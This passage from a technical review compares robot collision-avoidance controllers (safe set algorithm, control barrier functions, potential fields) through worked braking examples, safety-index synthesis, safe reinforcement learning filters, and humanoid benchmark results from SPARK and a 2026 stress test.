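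Tuned curves show what a method can achieve when someone tunes its settings on the same scenarios used to score it. An engineer who must choose settings in advance may do worse. SSS has a further advantage because Wei and Liu designed it after seeing how the other methods did on this benchmark. Testing the methods on new scenarios would have been fairer.

The simulated person also ignored the robot. Wei and Liu chose this so that every controller would face the same conditions and none could rely on the person to step aside. This is a sensible way to test safety, but a poor way to predict efficiency around people who react. In a separate test on the SCARA arm with a person who responded to the robot, Wei and Liu counted the goals of both, and the trade-off between safety and efficiency disappeared because the person cooperated. The later SPARK benchmark made the comparison on humanoid robots.

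### Safety indices as high-order barrier functions

The benchmark applied the CBF condition to a φ that already contained speed. A designer who starts from distance alone needs a high-order control barrier function if the robot takes accelerations. *Neural Barriers* (2026) notes that most mechanical systems and their safety requirements call for one. Tan, Shaw Cortez and Dimarogonas (2021), in *High-order Barrier Functions*, give a general definition, which for a robot controlled by acceleration has three steps:

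ψ₀ = h, ψ₁ = ψ̇₀ + κ₁(ψ₀), ψ₂ = ψ̇₁ + κ₂(ψ₁)

The controller keeps ψ₂ ≥ 0, which keeps ψ₁ and then ψ₀ at or above zero if both start there.

If h = d − d_min and κ₁(h) = h/k₁, the middle function ψ₁ equals −φ/k₁ for Liu's linear index φ = d_min − d − k₁ḋ. The squared-distance index also fits this form. In the braking example, φ = 1 − d² − 2ḋ equals −2ψ₁ if κ₁(h) = h(h + 2)/2, which increases over all possible distances. The CBF column of the braking table is therefore a high-order CBF for distance.

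Carnegie Mellon University's *Research Overview*, from Liu's lab, accordingly describes the safety index as "a nonlinear variant of high-order control barrier functions". Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), including Tomizuka and Liu, take a slightly different view in their tutorial *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They treat the high-order construction and the safety index as two methods for finding a CBF, since the definition gives no method for doing so. They add that nobody has an exact description of the protected set when the index is nonlinear and the system is of third order or higher.

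SSA and CBFs still differ in the condition they place on φ̇. At φ = 0, a CBF lets the robot stay on the boundary, for example by moving alongside a wall at the minimum distance, whereas SSA forces φ to decrease. Chen, Zhao and Liu (2023) argue in *Safety Index Synthesis with State-dependent Control Space* that this makes SSA more restrictive but also returns a robot that starts in an unsafe state to safety in finite time, while the 2019 version of high-order CBFs requires a safe start.

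Chen and his co-authors also point out that the 2014 proof of invariance relied on an unjustified assumption about which states the robot can reach. They prove the result without that assumption, provided that an acceptable command always exists.

Like SSA, CBF methods can bring a system back from outside the protected set. Tan and colleagues extended κ₁ and κ₂ to negative values and proved that, under mild conditions, such a system converges to the set, as Ames and colleagues had already stated for ordinary CBFs. The methods differ mainly in how quickly the system completes its return. From φ = 1 in the braking example, SSA brings φ to zero within two seconds, while the CBF condition with λ = 1 guarantees only that φ is below 0.14 by then and below 0.01 after five seconds.

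The finite-time guarantee applies only to φ. Chen and colleagues show that once φ is at or below zero, any violation of the distance limit shrinks exponentially, but this does not prove that the violation ever reaches zero. A robot that starts 10 centimetres too close might approach the limit without reaching it, though on a factory floor a remaining millimetre would hardly matter.

### Potential fields and barrier functions

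Singletary, Klingebiel and colleagues (2020), in *Comparative Analysis of Control Barrier Functions and Artificial Potential Fields*, proved a closer link between potential fields and CBFs than a shared formula. If U is a repulsive potential that grows without limit at the minimum distance, then

h = 1/(1 + U) − δ

is a CBF for a robot that takes velocity commands, where δ is a small positive constant. As the robot approaches the obstacle, U grows and h falls to zero just before the minimum distance. Every such potential yields a CBF, but not every CBF comes from a potential. The attraction to the goal then serves as u0, and the robot changes course only when u0 would break the condition.

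Li and Sun (2024), in *A Comparative Study of Artificial Potential Fields and Safety Filters*, set out to show that the potential field command itself solves a CBF program. They use the attraction as u0 and the repulsive potential as the barrier, and tighten the constraint by an amount that depends on the repulsive force. They assume that u0 violates this constraint everywhere within the obstacle's range.

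The printed proof contains a slip. Suppose the attraction drives the robot straight at an obstacle at 1 metre per second and the repulsion is 0.5. Under the potential field, the robot keeps approaching at 0.5, but under the printed program it backs away at 0.5. The two agree only when the forces are perpendicular. Adding the product of the two forces to the tightening restores the equivalence. The constraint in the corrected program moves with u0, so the command must always be safer than u0 by a fixed amount, which explains the unnecessary pushes that Liu criticized.

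Singletary and colleagues also compared the methods in a simulation where a robot had to pass two obstacles on its way to a goal. The potential field worked when its range was 1 metre or 25 centimetres, but the robot got stuck when the range was 50 centimetres and began to oscillate when it was 10. With the CBF, the robot reached the goal smoothly at every setting they tried. They then simulated a robot that is controlled by acceleration and tracks the computed velocity. This robot kept its distance with λ at 0.5 or 1 but not at 2, because the barrier depended on distance but not on speed.

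They then flew a quadrotor towards a point 5 metres away, past obstacles, through doorways 1 metre and 70 centimetres wide, and at a wall. The drone had to stay at least 30 centimetres from everything its laser scanner detected, which left a corridor of only 10 centimetres in the narrow doorway. It got through that doorway with the CBF but not with the potential field. With the potential field, the real drone also oscillated much more than the simulated one.

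Experts had tuned the potential field for this drone in simulation, while Singletary and colleagues left λ at 1 throughout, so tuning cannot explain the CBF's advantage. But the flights do not test the formal guarantee, because the CBF computed safe velocities as if the drone could adopt them instantly, and a standard flight controller then tracked them only as closely as it could.

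## Physical limits, learned indices and humanoid robots, 2020 to 2026

The 2014 guarantee for the safe set algorithm requires a suitable command to be available at every moment. Liu and Tomizuka showed this only for motors without limits, as Zhao, He and colleagues (2024) point out in *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

### Brakes that are too weak for the index

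In the earlier braking example, the robot approaches a fixed obstacle at 2 metres per second with k = 2. If η is set to zero, the safety index reaches zero 2.24 metres from the obstacle, where the algorithm requires braking at 4.47 metres per second squared. If the brakes deliver at most 3 metres per second squared, no available command satisfies the constraint, so the quadratic program has no solution. The robot could still stop safely, because it needs only 0.67 metres to stop and would come to rest more than half a metre outside the 1-metre limit.

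The problem here lies in the index, and changing k fixes it. With k = 4, φ reaches zero at 3 metres, where the required braking, 2dv/k, is exactly 3 metres per second squared. The required braking falls as the robot slows down, so the brakes are always strong enough. However, the robot must start slowing earlier and approach more slowly. At 2 metres from the obstacle, it may move at only 0.75 metres per second, compared with 1.5 when k is 2.

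Choosing the form and parameters of φ so that an allowed command always exists is called safety index synthesis. For a robot moving on a flat floor, Zhao and his co-authors derived a rule by hand. Their index is φ = σ + d_minⁿ − dⁿ − kḋ, where σ is a small margin, and the parameters must satisfy

n(σ + d_minⁿ + k·v_max)^((n−1)/n) / k ≤ a_brake / v_max

The worst case is a robot heading straight for the obstacle at top speed, at the greatest distance where φ is still zero or more. Turning does not help at that instant, so the robot must rely on braking alone. With n = 2, σ = 0 and the numbers from the braking example, the smallest k that satisfies the rule is 4.

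The rule sets η to zero and assumes that at most one obstacle is critical at any moment. Zhao and colleagues call the single-obstacle assumption easy to meet in practice. That is fair for a small vehicle on an open floor, but not for a humanoid reaching into a cupboard, where several obstacles are often critical at once.

### Proving that a command exists

Hand derivations become impractical for more complicated robots. Sum-of-squares programming automates part of the work, using the fact that a sum of squares can never be negative. In the braking example with k = 4, the required braking is dv/2, so the brakes suffice if dv never exceeds 6 while φ ≥ 0 and the speed is between 0 and 2. This identity proves it:

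72 − 12dv = (2d − 3v)² + 4(1 − d² + 4v) + (2 − v)(34 + 9v)

The squared term cannot be negative, 1 − d² + 4v equals φ, and the last product is at least zero at any permitted speed. The left side is therefore never negative, so dv ≤ 6. This proves the bound for infinitely many states without checking each one.

For a given index, a computer can search for such identities by convex optimization, as in Chen, Zhao and Liu's 2023 paper on safety index synthesis. The robot must be described in polynomials, and the calculation grows quickly with the number of variables. In *Dexterous Safe Control for Humanoids in Cluttered Environments*, Chen, Sun and Liu (2025) report that the method already requires heavy computation for a single constraint and usually covers only restricted ranges of states and commands.

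Even a proven index may be more cautious than necessary. With the same brakes, the linear index φ = 1 − d + kv works with k = 2/3, and the robot starts braking at 2.33 metres instead of 3. With the index φ = 1 − d + v²/6, which uses the exact stopping distance, it starts braking at 1.67 metres. The best formula can be written down for this robot, but not for a machine with many joints.

A neural network can represent a much wider range of shapes. In 2022 Simin Liu, Changliu Liu and John Dolan trained one using a "critic", a program that searches for states where the motors cannot satisfy the constraint, and a "learner", which changes the network to remove those failures. On a simulated quadcopter balancing a pendulum, the motors could satisfy the trained index's constraint and the system stayed safe in nearly every trial. The method produces a less cautious index but lacks the certainty of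 an algebraic proof, because the critic may miss failures.

Industrial arms also have a limit on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Liu, Chen and Liu's 2022 jerk-based safe set algorithm treats jerk as the command, so its index must include acceleration as well as distance and speed. They ran it on a FANUC LR Mate 200iD/7L, the model used in the 2018 tests, and the arm consistently kept a safe distance from people while it worked.

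### Safety during trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a task by trying actions and receiving rewards, and some of the actions it tries are dangerous. The safe set algorithm could filter them out, but it needs the functions f and g, which designers of learning systems often do not have. They usually have a simulator, which takes a state and a command and returns the next state, and the implicit safe set algorithm uses only the simulator.

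The algorithm tests a command by simulating one step and calculating φ in the resulting state. A command passes if the new φ is no larger than φ − η or zero, whichever is higher. If the learner's command fails, the algorithm searches outwards from it in several random directions, doubling its step until it finds a command that passes. It then repeatedly halves the interval to locate the boundary between failing and passing commands, and chooses the nearest passing command it has found. If every direction fails, it searches an increasingly fine grid. This search must eventually succeed because the design rule guarantees that a passing command exists.

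Simulating the whole step also accounts for what happens between commands. In a small test with 0.01-second steps, φ jumped to a large positive value when commands were calculated as if time were continuous, but fell steadily to zero when they were checked over the full step.

Zhao and his co-authors combined the filter with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, and tested it on eight navigation and pushing tasks in Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments. The table shows one task, which has four hazard zones of radius 0.15. Both columns give results relative to PPO without any safety measures.

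| Method | Reward | Cost of violations |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with a penalty for violations (PPO-Lagrangian) | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Constrained policy optimization | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| PPO with a learned linear safety layer | 1.04 | 0.95 |
| PPO with the implicit safe set algorithm | 0.90 | 0.00 |

The filtered learner had no violations on any of the eight tasks. Its reward averaged 95 per cent of what the three other safe learning methods earned, with a standard deviation of 9 points. It did worst when pushing a box among four hazards, where it earned 73 per cent of plain PPO's reward. A larger k lowered the reward, so it makes sense to use the smallest k the rule allows.

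These results are strong, but the filter's predictions came from the same simulator in which the robot was moving, so they had no modelling error. The filter was also slow, taking 0.076 seconds per search for the simple robot and 0.461 seconds for a four-legged robot with 12 commands. Simulation took up nearly all of this time, which a faster model or parallel computing could reduce.

### Too many constraints at once

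A humanoid in a cluttered space needs more than one safety index. If it tracks only the closest pair of robot part and obstacle, moving the elbow away from a shelf may push the hand into a wall. Chen and colleagues therefore gave every pair its own index. Their model of the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, covers the body with 19 spheres. Ten obstacles produce 190 pairs, and another 29 pairs cover collisions between parts of the robot. With 50 obstacles, the total is 979.

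Each index adds a half-space of acceptable commands, and these half-spaces may have no point in common. The paper describes three causes:

- A collision may be physically unavoidable, for instance when an obstacle moves towards a robot that is already boxed in.
- The indices may contradict each other. A wrist between two close shelves gets one instruction to move up and another to move down, although it could simply slide out.
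- The required speed may suit one pose and not another. An extended arm can move its hand away from an obstacle faster than a bent one.

Synthesis is of little use at this scale. The paper cites a method for combining several barrier functions that took over 1,000 seconds on a problem with four dimensions and two constraints.

The simplest remedy is to relax the constraints. The relaxed safe set algorithm adds a slack variable sᵢ ≥ 0 to each one, so that it becomes φ̇ᵢ ≤ −η + sᵢ, and penalizes slack in the same optimization that keeps the command close to u0. If the penalty is too small, the robot performs its task better but less safely.

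The projected safe set algorithm separates the two goals. It first ignores the task and finds the smallest total slack that makes the constraints compatible with each other and with the input limits. It then fixes that slack and picks the command closest to u0. The second optimization always has a solution, and the engineer doesn't have to tune a trade-off between task and safety.

In the shelf example, suppose each constraint requires the wrist to move away at 0.5 metres per second. Minimising the sum of squared slacks gives each constraint a slack of 0.5, so the wrist does not move up or down but can still slide out. The method as tested weights all constraints equally, so this happens even if the wrist is 1 centimetre from the upper shelf and 4 from the lower one, when moving towards the middle would be better. Chen and his co-authors suggest giving more weight to urgent constraints but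 leave this for later work.

Relaxation also removes the guarantee, because once any slack is needed, the resulting violation can't be bounded. In the braking example with k = 2, η = 0 and the weak brakes, the projected algorithm brakes as hard as it can from 2.24 metres, but eases off as soon as it can stop φ from rising. By then φ is about 0.22, and the robot ends up roughly 12 centimetres inside the limit, which it would not have crossed under full braking. A margin of η = 0.5 prevents the violation in this case.

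Still, relaxation is much better than ignoring the problem. When the plain safe set algorithm found no solution in the G1 tests, the software passed u0 to the robot unchanged. In the braking example, a robot controlled this way would drive at full speed until 1.5 metres, too late to stop before the limit.

Chen and his co-authors ran all three versions on eight simulated tasks of 2,000 steps each. Conflicts were more frequent with more obstacles, with moving obstacles and with the robot's base fixed. The projected algorithm violated the constraints least. They also tried 54 penalty settings for the relaxed version, which matched the projected one only when carefully tuned for each task. Plain SSA often had fewer conflicts than either, because the simulated obstacles were not solid and the robot's arms passed through them into empty space.

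An operator wearing an Apple Vision Pro headset guided both arms of a real G1 inside a cabinet and deliberately made risky movements. The algorithm blocked the ones that would have caused collisions, relaxing some constraints to do so. The paper shows this in photographs but gives no distances or number of trials for the real robot, so the demonstration is little evidence of how often the method would fail.

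### Tuning the index for many links

Engineers can also reduce conflicts before the robot starts moving. In *Whole-Body Safe Control of Robotic Systems with Koopman Neural Dynamics* (2026), Jung, Abuduweili and colleagues adapted the learner and critic to a seven-joint Kinova arm. They used the index φ = d_minⁿ − dⁿ + βd for each link and tuned only n and β. The critic moved simulated arm poses to the edge of a 20-centimetre clearance around an obstacle and searched for those where no permitted joint speeds could satisfy the constraints.

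Their paper, published in March 2026, also replaces the robot's equations with a learned model. In this model, called a Koopman model, a neural network adds coordinates to the state so that the next state is approximately a linear function of the current state and command. Because the model is linear, the controller can plan nine steps ahead by solving a single quadratic program that includes both the task and the safety constraints.

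With one obstacle chasing the arm, tuning reduced the number of steps where the controller found no solution from 108 to 42 out of 4,000. With seven more obstacles, the number fell from 632 to 113, which is still about one in every 35 steps. In their other experiments, Jung and colleagues added slack.

The planner took about 10 milliseconds per step with one obstacle, while the more accurate of two nonlinear planners took 413. The slower planner followed the target more closely, to within 1 centimetre on average instead of 7, but it hit an obstacle. On the real arm, the learned model's error in predicting the gripper's position averaged 3.1 centimetres and reached 14.3, which would use up most of the 20-centimetre clearance. The group also tested a four-legged robot in simulation, but no humanoid.

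### A benchmark for humanoids

*SPARK* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source kit, built around the G1 humanoid, for comparing safety methods. Users can swap the robot model, task, obstacles and safety method separately, and run the same controller in simulation or on the real robot. The eight benchmark tasks differ in whether the robot moves only its upper body or also travels across the floor, whether there are 10 or 50 obstacles, and whether the obstacles move.

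One measure is the share of trials in which the robot reaches its goal within 200 steps without a collision. With 50 obstacles, the percentages were:

| Method | Whole body, still | Whole body, moving | Fixed base, still | Fixed base, moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSS | 93 | 85 | 90 | 80 |
| CBF | 93 | 85 | 70 | 48 |
| SSA | 93 | 78 | 87 | 82 |
| SMA | 63 | 47 | 95 | 95 |
| PFM | 57 | 57 | 42 | 42 |

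SSS again did well overall, SMA again won some tasks outright, and PFM was weak, much as in 2019. PFM pushes only the point closest to an obstacle, which is a poor way to steer a body with 20 degrees of freedom. (The paper reports 50 trials per task, but the percentages are all multiples of one-sixtieth, which fits 60.)

Tuning explains some of the differences. Sun and colleagues chose the setting that best balanced safety and efficiency for each method on each task. SMA's constant was between 6 and 40 on seven tasks, but only 0.1 on the whole-body task with 50 moving obstacles. At 0.1 the method barely corrects the robot, so its 47 per cent on that task partly reflects how they weighed safety against efficiency.

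SPARK also leaves out limits on how quickly a robot can brake. Its controllers choose velocities and assume that the robot adopts them immediately, so an index based on distance alone is enough. Sun and his co-authors acknowledge that real motors may lag behind, and that the benchmark does not separate unavoidable collisions from those a better method would have prevented.

### The stress test of May 2026

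Ghosh, Sow and Zhang (2026) repeated one SPARK task and then made it harder in *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters*. The simulated G1 had to reach goals with its whole body among fixed obstacles. They first ran six methods for 5,000 steps with each of three random seeds. SMA had the fewest steps in collision. PFM had the most but came closest to its goals. In SPARK, it had usually tracked them worst.

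They then varied the number of obstacles. The table gives the number of time steps in which some part of the robot overlapped an obstacle, followed by the mean final distance in metres between the arm and the goal.

| Method | 5 obstacles | 15 obstacles | 30 obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBF | 0 / 0.046 | 35 / 0.060 | 106 / 0.091 |
| SSS | 0 / 0.047 | 164 / 0.058 | 136 / 0.093 |
| SMA | 0 / 0.048 | 168 / 0.050 | 96 / 0.068 |
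| SSA | 166 / 0.047 | 314 / 0.050 | 294 / 0.074 |
| PFM | 0 / 0.062 | 258 / 0.079 | 646 / 0.143 |

SSA did badly here. It was the only method that collided in the tests with 5 obstacles, and it had the most collision steps in those with 15. Conflicting constraints may be the reason. SSA requires every index that reaches zero to fall at the full rate η, while CBF and SSS require almost no decrease at that point, so their constraints are easier to satisfy together. Some runs printed repeated "No Solution" messages, but Ghosh and colleagues did not count them, so this explanation remains untested. The crowding results omit the relaxed versions of SSA and SSS, which were in the first comparison and would have been the most informative here.

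Unequal tuning could produce the same pattern. The paper does not give any method's settings, and SPARK's own settings differ widely between methods and tasks. For the whole-body task with 10 fixed obstacles, SPARK used η = 0.8 for SSA and λ = 80 for CBF, but with 50 obstacles it used η = 0.2 and λ = 100. Settings chosen for 10 obstacles may therefore work better for one method than another at 30.

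Chance probably affected the results too. SMA, SSS and SSA all had fewer collision steps with 30 obstacles than with 15, which is hard to explain except by where the obstacles happened to be. Each full run took several hours, which limited the number of seeds. PFM's 646 steps are far enough from the other results to be convincing, but the order of the methods in the middle of the table may be due to chance.

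Ghosh and his co-authors also added random errors to the distances that the methods received, with standard deviations from 2 to 10 centimetres, in runs of 2,000 steps. PFM deteriorated sharply at low and medium noise, SMA deteriorated moderately, and CBF and SSS stayed fairly stable. SSA was safer with noise than its result without noise would suggest, which may again be chance.

In a separate test, they delayed the distances by up to 10 steps. The methods had similar numbers of collision steps, with PFM lowest and SSA highest at the longest delay. Because the obstacles stood still, the old distances were wrong only by the amount the robot had moved. The same delay would be more dangerous with a person walking towards the robot.
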